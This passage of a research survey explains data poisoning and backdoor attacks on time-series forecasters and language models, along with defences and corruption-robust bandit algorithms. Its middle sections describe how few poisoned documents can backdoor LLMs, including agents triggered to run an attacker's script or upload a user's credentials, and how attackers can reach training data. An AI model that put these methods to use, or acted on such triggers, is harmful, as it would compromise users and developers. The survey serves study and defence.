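where the averages are for a given input history. If the attacker makes traffic 30 vehicles higher on average after the trigger, the forecast rises by 30. The attacker can vary the individual changes as a disguise, but the model averages out the variation and learns only what the changes have in common.

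*TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on traffic data, models poisoned with BackTime missed the attacker's pattern by 14.2 on average when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the same models missed the real traffic by 17.6, so they matched the attacker's pattern more closely than they normally matched the real traffic.

Obioma and colleagues measure success by the share of triggered forecasts that are closer to the attacker's pattern than to the truth, minus the same share for forecasts without the trigger. The subtraction corrects for forecasts that are close to the pattern by chance. In their tests on traffic, weather and electricity data, BackTime scored 0.64 on average. Two other attacks scored between 0.58 and 1.00, depending on the dataset.

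### How much data the attacker must control

Papers on BackTime usually give its poisoning rate as 3 per cent of time steps and 30 per cent of channels. The 3 per cent covers only the time steps where an attack starts. Each attack overwrites 11 steps, four for the trigger and seven for the pattern, so the attacker replaces up to 33 per cent of the values in the chosen channels, or about 10 per cent of all values in the dataset. Both shares are somewhat lower if the altered stretches overlap.

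The altered values also reach many training examples, as $c$ did in the table of order 2. Obioma and colleagues note that if a model takes $L$ steps as input and forecasts $H$, a block of $k$ altered steps enters $L+H+k-1$ training windows. One altered value therefore enters $2+1+1-1=3$ rows for an autoregressive model of order 2, and each altered block in BackTime enters $12+12+11-1=34$ windows. If attacks start at 3 per cent of the steps, a training window overlaps at least one altered block on average.

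Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, use the same rates for an attack called TDBA, which can delay the pattern by a different amount in each channel. For example, an attacker could insert a trigger at six in the evening that makes a traffic model forecast congestion an hour later on the main road and earlier on side roads. The attacker doesn't know which model the victim will train but has access to the full training data.

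On weather data, forecasts missed the attacker's pattern by an average of 3.7 under one version of TDBA, compared with 23.2 under BackTime, with almost the same accuracy on clean inputs. TDBA's advantage was much smaller on two of the three traffic datasets. The comparison also favours TDBA, because BackTime was designed for patterns that follow the trigger immediately.

An attacker who controls the training process can alter less data. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an outside company that a victim uses to train its model. The attacker can change one training window without changing the others that overlap with it, which is impossible for someone who can only edit the stored series. It can also change the training objective to give more weight to the poisoned windows.

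BadTime poisons 10 per cent of the windows by default, and Xiang and colleagues report that 1 per cent is enough. In some poisoned windows the true future already resembles the attacker's pattern, and in others it is very different. If all the poisoned windows were of one kind, the model might associate the pattern with their other features instead of the trigger.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Data altered |
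| --- | --- | --- |
| Alfeld and colleagues | The stored series | Any value, within a small total budget |
| BackTime and TDBA | The stored series, and later the live inputs | Up to about 10% of all values |
| BadTime | The training process, and later some live inputs | 10% of training windows, or as little as 1% |

BadTime also works on much longer forecasts. Xiang and colleagues tested it on seven datasets and six kinds of model, with forecasts of 96 steps. The average distance from the attacker's pattern was 0.29 for BadTime, 0.67 for BackTime and about 0.72 for unattacked models, so BackTime had little effect at this length. In another test, on electricity transformer data, BadTime brought forecasts of 720 steps about 40 per cent closer to the pattern than BackTime did.

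A simpler method is to plant the trigger twice. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a competition whose organisers added pairs of identical triggers to spacecraft data at regular intervals. The first copy serves as the input and the second as the target, so the model learns to forecast a repeat of any trigger it receives. The organisers warn that such false forecasts could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode.

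### Why backdoors are hard to find, and what gives them away

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 defences against backdoors, most of them designed for classifiers, and found that they worked poorly on forecasting models. Defences that discard suspicious training windows work poorly because most channels in a poisoned window are clean and mask the signal from the poisoned channels. Other defences look for examples that the model learns unusually quickly or slowly, but the model's errors on poisoned and clean windows become similar after a few passes through the data. Retraining on data known to be clean helped somewhat, but a victim may not have such data.

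TimeGuard, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, evaluates each channel separately and trains only on the stretches that seem reliable. Against the BackTime attack on traffic data, it raised the average distance between the forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3, while the error on clean inputs rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. When the researchers changed TimeGuard to evaluate whole windows instead of single channels, the protection almost disappeared.

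A victim of BadTime receives a finished model and has to repair it. Xiang and colleagues found that further training on 5 per cent of the original clean data removed between 18 and 52 per cent of the backdoor's effect, depending on the dataset. Training on half of the data removed 86 to 95 per cent, but the victim then has to redo much of the training it paid for. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed in either case, so the victim can't use it to judge whether the repair has worked.

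The attacker has to repeat the same pattern for the model to learn it, and this repetition also leaves evidence in the data. Obioma and colleagues found that BackTime and TDBA planted patterns with the same shape each time, giving a correlation of 1.00. In clean traffic data, the typical correlation between data from the same time on successive days was 0.19 to 0.24. In electricity data it could reach 0.98, because demand follows a similar pattern every day. A defender therefore has to look for repetition beyond the normal daily cycle.

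Before training, the SafeTime defence flags channels with unusual repetition and replaces their training targets with estimates calculated from the other channels at the same moment. The triggers stay in the data, but normal values now follow them. This reduced BackTime's average score from 0.64 to 0.01. SafeTime flagged 351 of the 352 poisoned channels even when the attacker could run the whole defence on each candidate attack before choosing one.

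SafeTime depends on having enough clean channels closely related to the poisoned ones. It suits a network of traffic sensors, but a buyer with only one company's profit history has no other channels from which to reconstruct the true figures.

### Foundation models

There is less evidence on time-series foundation models. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned the training data of a forecaster built on a large language model. The TimeGuard defence then made the distance between its forecasts and the attacker's pattern at least five times as large, which suggests that the backdoor had worked well without the defence. *Mind the Intention* (2026), which designs backdoors to disrupt the operation of electricity networks, leaves out forecasters based on language models, partly because of doubts about whether a controllable backdoor can be implanted in them.

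If a company trains a foundation model further on its own records, someone who falsifies those records can change the model. If the company uses the model as supplied, the false records are only inputs, and an attacker who wanted to plant a lasting backdoor would have to reach the developer's training process or the large collection of series the model was trained on. The rates for BackTime and BadTime are a poor guide to how much of that collection the attacker would need to control, because in those tests the victim trained on a single dataset that the attacker had poisoned.

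## How much poisoned text does it take to corrupt a language model?

In the backdoor attacks on traffic forecasters, the attacker overwrote up to a tenth of the training data. Nobody could do that to a large language model, because developers train these models on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly from the public web. An attacker controls only some of the documents, so the practical question is how many they must poison to corrupt the model.

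As with other neural networks, the attacker can't calculate the best poison exactly, so researchers plant documents, train the model and measure the effect. The usual aim is again a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase or topic.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning on a much smaller set of example conversations then turns it into an assistant. Developers often add preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. An attacker may be able to poison the data for only one of these stages.

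### An early test on code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked models that suggest the next piece of code to a programmer. Their attacker wants the model to recommend insecure settings, such as ECB, an encryption mode that reveals when two blocks of data are identical. Developers train these models on popular public code, so the attacker can poison them by adding files to a public project, without any other access to the training. The trigger is code that programmers write themselves, such as the line where they choose an encryption mode, so the attacker never has to alter anyone's inputs.

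Adding a few such files to the training data was enough to influence the model's suggestions. In tests of a stronger attack, which fine-tunes the model directly on the false files, the model's confidence in the insecure setting almost always rose from between 0 and 20 per cent to between 30 and 100 per cent. In a model based on GPT-2, ECB went from never being the first suggestion to always being first. A targeted version of the attack raised this rate from 0 to 73 per cent in one chosen project, while the model almost never put ECB first in other projects.

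Some research on poisoning during pretraining has assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models need more training data, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison.

### A near-constant number of documents

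Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smallest sizes and repeated every setting three times, for 72 models in all.

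The measure of success was the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 means noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
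| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, but the attack works equally well. The models also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text by then.

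In a second experiment, the team continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned examples meant to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each weight update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

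Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80 per cent success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula for the success rate $s$ with $\beta$ poisoned examples among $n$:

$$s=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{\log\big(\log(n/2)/\log(1/s)\big)}{\log(1/0.9)}.$$

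The required $\beta$ depends on the size of the dataset only through the logarithm of a logarithm, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by about five, whatever the success rate. The researchers caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much more than dataset size. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate they tried and only 20 at the highest.

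Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish is unusually convenient to test because researchers can measure it during pretraining. The largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. Because the team pretrained with only three document counts, the true threshold could double between the smallest and largest model, for example from 110 to 220, without changing which attacks succeeded. The models' similar learning curves make such a doubling less likely.

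### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

A trigger that never occurs in clean text is like a bandit arm with its own coefficients. Clean data about other things contains no evidence about the trigger or the arm, so it can't correct what the model learned from the poison.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when the prompt mentioned the name Michael, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered 72 per cent of the prompts with that name in German, and none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone had no effect, so longer training does not explain the result.

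Clarke and colleagues propose ridge regression as a possible explanation. In a simple version, the model predicts 1 for the attacker's behaviour and 0 for normal behaviour. Every training example has a task feature equal to 1. The poisoned examples also have a trigger feature, which is weaker and equals 0.5. With $N$ poisoned examples, $B$ clean ones and $\lambda=1$, the trigger raises the prediction on a new, unrelated task by

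$$\frac{N}{N+4+4N/(B+1)}.$$

| Clean examples | 1 poisoned | 10 poisoned | 100 poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Without clean examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, and ridge regression attributes most of the behaviour to the stronger feature, the task. Clean examples show that the task alone does not produce the behaviour, so the regression attributes it to the trigger instead. After that, more clean data barely changes the effect, which approaches $N/(N+4)$ and depends only on the number of poisoned examples, $N$.

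This relies on $\lambda$ staying the same as the dataset grows. If the developer increased $\lambda$ in proportion to the number of examples, the pull towards zero would grow too, and the poisoned share would matter again. A neural network is also much more complicated than a regression with two features.

### How the number depends on the behaviour

The figure of 250 applies to one behaviour. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), fine-tuned models began nearly every triggered answer with "Sure" after 20 to 50 poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed far more to make a coding agent upload its user's credentials alongside the requested work once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no run with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data. The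 backdoor became common from about 1,000 examples.

Near such a threshold, the result depends partly on chance. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the training four times with different random seeds. The success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent, although the training loss was almost identical.

Susceptibility also varies between models with no obvious pattern. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor that causes misclassification worked almost perfectly on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2 to 15 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet that model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stops it from refusing harmful requests. Another backdoor, which steers the sentiment of answers, worked on models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed on those with 7 and 70 billion.

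*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that making models produce gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The closest test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), supports this caution. Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script.

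When 0.1 per cent of the tokens (about 500,000 documents) were poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts. This implies an average success rate of at least 8 per cent per attempt. The trigger was a kind of file path that can occur in a user's own request. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker must plant in the agent's input, the figure was 10.5 per cent.

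Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string. In a single training run, the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This was a much weaker effect than the gibberish that a tenth as many documents reliably produced. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. The results do suggest that larger models are more susceptible. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion.

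### When does the share matter?

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The number of poisoned tokens predicts the result better than their share of the training data does, even though ordinary text about such familiar topics might be expected to dilute the poison. The paper reports the share, but the number can be calculated from the share and the model's size, since each model read about 40 tokens per parameter.

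| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The larger model was trained on eleven times as much text as the smaller one, presumably including more about the companies, yet the same amount of poisoned text shifted it about as far. The larger model may learn more from each example, which would hide some of the dilution caused by the extra text.

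The poisoned share of the training text is the better measure when the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise was approximately $C\varepsilon^a$ for a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, so it shrinks towards zero as clean data dilutes the poison.

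In the simplest theory, $a=2$, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. A small poisoned share shifts the model's weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Since the model starts at the point of lowest loss, where the loss curve is flat, a small shift raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of its size. In the experiments, $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues show that rare, extreme examples in the data can produce such exponents.

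To do lasting damage, a campaign of general sabotage would have to grow along with the training data, while a backdoor may need only a fixed number of documents. Poison Fountain, a general sabotage campaign that began in January 2026, gives website owners links to faulty code for AI companies' crawlers to collect, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026).

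The balance between poisoned and clean data also affects how well a backdoor stays hidden. A backdoored model is much easier to catch if it misbehaves without its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 36 backdoored models on data in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, and 31 of them misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed at or below that rate.

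### Does later training remove the effect?

A developer who unknowingly pretrains on poisoned text will usually train the model further on cleaner data. Studies disagree about whether this helps. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor survived every later stage of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor in fine-tuning and found that clean preference training switched it off.

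| Study | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a malicious command | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Graf and colleagues | Favouring one company | Fine-tuning | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | Fine-tuning on 100 corrective examples | Over 80% | Under 30% |
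| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Giving harmful answers | Preference training | Over 90% | No difference from answers without the trigger |

One possible reason is how closely the later training relates to the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues used corrective examples that paired German questions with English answers, which directly contradicted the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used clean data that taught the agent to use a command line, but not what to do when the trigger appeared.

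Ordinary training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. The decline was much slower in pretraining.

The evidence on model size is contradictory too. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning left about 40 per cent of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in the two largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, as did an earlier study, cited by Souly and colleagues, of backdoors planted in fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues tested only models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and their poison had no trigger, so ordinary conversations may have overwritten it more easily.

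A developer can't rely on standard tests to show whether the backdoor is gone. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model.

### What does the attacker have to control?

The public web is the most open route into pretraining data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. This would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public training corpus, which is more than a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Carlini and colleagues also calculated that poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images, would cost about $60.

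Placing text on a web page does not guarantee that it reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a random web page would end up in training data:

1. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments.
2. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.
3. About 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality.

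Multiplying the three gives 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the data. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to try only about 6,300. But the researchers worked with stored copies of pages, not live sites, so they did not measure how many comments a site's spam filter would block.

The comparison with 250 documents also favors the attacker because it counts each comment as one document. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need many more comments.

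To poison a code model, an attacker needs a project popular enough for developers to include in the training data. Schuster and colleagues found that a Python project with about 600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, ranked among the 5,000 most popular. Several online services claimed to sell stars.

Fine-tuning data is harder for an attacker to reach, but each false example has more effect. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Developers also download published datasets and partly trained models. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned versions of these can lead coding agents to run malicious code. In the study by Pallakonda and colleagues, the attacker publishes the finished model and so controls all of its fine-tuning. If a developer trains on users' ratings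 of answers, an attacker can submit false ratings.

Reported incidents are difficult to interpret because an AI search tool can repeat a claim from a current web page without any change to the underlying model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that spreads false stories for AI systems to pick up. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated the group's false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. If the search tool took the claim from a current web page, this was a deployment-time attack, and the claim would disappear from the summaries once the tool stopped retrieving the false posts.

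## How far do robust learners and data checks limit the damage?

Most of the bandits in the earlier attacks treated every reward as genuine. A defender can instead design a learner that allows for some false rewards, or check part of the data.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the model behind most robust bandits. In each round, every arm has a true reward between 0 and 1, which an attacker may change. The corruption level $C$ is the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. One example is click fraud, in which bots repeatedly trigger an ad without clicking on it to make a competing ad look better. The goal is a learner whose regret is close to normal when $C=0$ and rises gradually with $C$.

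Ordinary algorithms fail this test because they rely on a few early records. Active arm elimination, for instance, tries all the arms in turn and permanently drops any that are clearly behind. An attacker can make it drop the best arm by falsifying a number of early rewards proportional to $\log T$.

False rewards can shift an average of $N$ records by at most $C/N$. A designer who knows $C$ can correct for this by adding $C/N$ to the learner's margin of error, so that the learner waits longer before dropping an arm.

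When the total corruption $C$ is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm at different speeds. A copy that controls one round in a hundred receives, on average, a hundredth of the corruption. The slow copies take longer to learn, but when they rule out an arm, the faster copies drop it too. With $K$ arms, regret is at most about $KC$ times its normal level.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, turned this multiplication into an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs of growing length:

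1. It estimates how far each arm is behind the best, using only rewards from the previous epoch.
2. It plans to show an arm with an estimated gap $\Delta$ a number of times proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so even a bad arm gets some displays.
3. It draws the arm for each round at random in these proportions.

BARBAR never drops an arm, so it can recover if early corruption makes a good arm look bad. Corruption adds a term proportional to $KC$ to its regret, where $K$ is the number of arms and $C$ is the corruption level. With 10 arms, a corruption level of 100 and a regret of 1,000 without corruption, the earlier bound is about a million and BARBAR's is about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

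BARBAR's constants are large, however, so with 10 arms, a million rounds and a 1 per cent chance of failure, it chooses uniformly at random for the first 123,000 rounds. Its successor BARBAT, from *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025), fixes the length of each epoch so that false rewards can't change it, and reduces the corruption term from $KC$ to $C$.

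### Attackers who wait for the learner's choice

The three guarantees above assume that the attacker commits to all changes before the learner draws an arm, but in the online reward attacks described earlier, the attacker sees the chosen arm first.

Suppose a bandit that chooses at random picks r
ival arms in 5,000 of a million rounds. An attacker who sees each choice before acting can erase the rewards in just those rounds. An attacker who must commit before the choice has to erase the rivals' rewards in all million rounds to get the same effect, which makes $C$ up to 200 times larger. UCB gives no such protection, because anyone who knows its data can predict its next choice.

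An attacker gains even more by waiting when the algorithm reweights rare observations. If a learner shows an arm in 1 per cent of rounds, it may multiply each reward from that arm by 100 to make up for the rounds in which it didn't show the arm. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, point out that if an attacker waits for such a round, the false reward is multiplied by 100 too. Their algorithm avoids these large multipliers and handles true rewards that change from round to round, but it must be given $C$.

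Guarantees against an attacker who sees the learner's choice come mainly from work on linear bandits whose arms share one coefficient vector of length $d$. For these, *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) shows that the best achievable corruption term is proportional to $\sqrt d$ times the corruption level if the attacker commits before seeing the choice, and to $d$ times that level if the attacker waits to see it. However, the two cases measure corruption differently.

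*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) uses robust phased elimination to defend against the stronger attacker. In each phase, the learner plays a selection of the remaining arms many times each and averages the rewards. It then drops the arms that trail the best one by more than noise and corruption could explain. This method requires the same arms, with the same features, in every round, so it doesn't suit a site whose visitors differ.

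### How weighting limits a single record

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, allow the contexts to change. They modify OFUL, the relative of LinUCB from the offline attack, so that it gives less weight to records it knows little about:

1. The learner picks the arm with the highest estimated reward plus exploration bonus, as usual. Let $x_t$ be that arm's features.
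2. It calculates its uncertainty about the arm, $u_t=\sqrt{x_t^\top V_t^{-1}x_t}$, which is the bonus without its constant.
3. It gives the new record the weight $w_t=\min\{1,\ \kappa/u_t\}$, where $\kappa$ is a threshold set in advance.
4. It refits the ridge regression with these weights, which also enter $V_t$.

If the attacker changes a reward by $c$, the error in the coefficients, measured on the scale of the exploration bonus, grows by at most $w_tu_t|c|\le\kappa|c|$. Changes totaling $C$ therefore add at most $\kappa C$, and the learner enlarges its bonus by that amount. If $\kappa$ is about $\sqrt d/C$, the increase is about $\sqrt d$, which is no more than ordinary noise already requires.

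The table shows the effect with a single feature equal to 1, $\lambda=1$ and $\kappa=0.1$. The last two columns give the change in the estimate when an attacker turns one non-click into a click.

| $V_t$ before the record | Uncertainty | Weight | Shift, ordinary regression | Shift, weighted regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no data) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
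| 25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The weight depends on the context, not the reward, so the learner doesn't have to detect false records. But the weighting also discounts honest records. In this example, the weighted learner needs about 180 displays to reach the last row, while ordinary regression needs 99.

When $C$ is known, the method from He and colleagues has a proven regret bound of about $d\sqrt T+dC$. In the bounds for earlier methods, the corruption term was $dC\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds with $C=100$, ignoring $d$ and constants, this lowers the bound from 101,000 to 1,100.

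The factor $d$ can be large. A site with separate coefficients for each article can use the same method by stacking all the coefficients into one long vector, but with 20 articles and six features, $d$ is 120.

### What if the learner does not know the total?

Even a learner that knows $C$ can't avoid regret proportional to $dC$ in the worst case. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated arms and the attacker erases the best arm's rewards the first $C$ times the learner picks it. The learner doesn't know which arm this is, so it has to try every arm about $C$ times to find it.

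If the learner doesn't know $C$, it has to guess an upper limit $\bar C$. He et al. show that their algorithm's regret is at most about $d\sqrt T+d\bar C$ as long as $C$ doesn't exceed $\bar C$. If it does, the guarantee fails and regret can grow in proportion to $T$. Setting $\bar C=\sqrt T$ keeps the bound growing at the same rate as it would without an attack, so over a million rounds the learner can tolerate a total corruption of about 1,000 with little added regret.

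Bogunovic and colleagues prove that a learner with low regret can't do much better. Their lower bound resembles the false world of the online attacks:

1. In an honest world arm A is best. A learner with regret $R$ rarely picks arm B there.
2. In a second world B is best, but whenever the learner picks B, the attacker lowers its reward to what it would be in the first world.
3. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart, so it rarely picks B in the second world either, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$.
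4. The attacker pays only when the learner picks B, so a budget of about $2R$ is enough.

A learner that explores more is harder to fool because the attacker has to intervene more often, but it also loses more reward when nobody attacks. To withstand a strong attacker with a budget of 50,000 over a million rounds, it has to accept worst-case regret on the order of 50,000 or more, even on uncorrupted data.

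Not knowing the total corruption $C$ hurts the learner much less when the attacker must commit before the learner acts. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) cites an earlier regret bound of about $d\sqrt T+d^{3/2}C$ for unknown $C$ when contexts are independent from round to round, and extends it to contexts that each depend on the previous one.

| Method | Does the attacker see the chosen arm first? | Regret from corruption, $C$ known | Regret from corruption, $C$ unknown |
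| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lykouris and colleagues | No | Not compared here | Normal regret × $KC$ |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | Same as unknown | $KC$ |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | Yes | $d^{3/2}C$ | $d^{3/2}C+C^2$, for $C$ below about $\sqrt T/d$ |
| He and colleagues | Yes | $dC$ | No extra growth up to $\sqrt T$, no protection above it |

These guarantees extend to some other attacks, such as swapping one arm for another. Each swap makes the learner's reward wrong by at most 1, so it adds at most 1 to $C$. Extra fake records fall outside the model, which allows only one record per round, for the arm the learner chose.

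### False contexts

In *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022) also cover attackers who alter contexts. They measure the size of such an attack by the total length of the changes to all the arms' features.

RobustBandit has two layers. The lower layer is LinUCB with a bonus enlarged to allow for a corruption level $C'$. The upper layer is a second bandit whose arms are possible values of $C'$ (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on). At regular intervals, the upper layer picks a new value based on the rewards each has brought so far, and LinUCB restarts without any of its earlier data, false or genuine.

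The algorithm doesn't need to know the total corruption $C$ or which kind of data the attacker changes, but its guarantee is weak. The regret bound is about $\sqrt d\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4}$ plus a smaller term. With the settings from the researchers' tests ($d=10$ features, $C=100$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$ rounds), the bound is about 10 million, although regret can't exceed one million.

For bandits with more general reward models, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) proves a bound that grows with $\sqrt{TC}$, where $C$ is the number of corrupted rounds. The bound assumes that the attacker chooses those rounds in advance.

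### Results in simulations

RobustBandit did better in practice than its bound suggests. Ding and colleagues tested it with 20 arms on simulated, MovieLens and Netflix data, against two attacks that falsified rewards. It had lower regret than LinUCB, LinTS and a greedy algorithm in every case. A version that never restarts did better still, although it has no proven guarantee. These tests don't show how well the method handles false contexts.

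Bogunovic and colleagues found that average regret can hide the benefit of a robust learner. In a test with 50 arms, 40,000 rounds and a total corruption of 150, robust phased elimination, LinUCB and Thompson sampling ended with similar average regret. But in the worst two of ten runs, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling was still rising steadily at the end, while the robust algorithm's had levelled off.

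They also prove that a greedy algorithm with no built-in defence can resist attacks if contexts vary enough in every direction. When all arms share the same coefficients, each display then provides information about every arm, so an attacker can't stop the algorithm from collecting honest data about the rivals. On MovieLens, greedy, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from a corruption of 150 within 20,000 rounds. Ding and colleagues object that such variety is rare in practice, because a bandit receives rewards only for the arms it picks, and the features of those arms are far from a random sample.

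*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) deals with false rewards and extreme noise together by combining weights like those of He and colleagues with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. In tests with 5,000 rounds and a corruption of 0 or 100, the algorithm matched the regret of a 2025 method under moderately heavy noise and ran several orders of magnitude faster. Under more extreme noise, the older method's regret grew almost linearly even without an attack, while the new algorithm's regret grew more slowly. Tani and Futami write that the algorithm doesn't need to know the total corruption, but it does need an upper limit on it.

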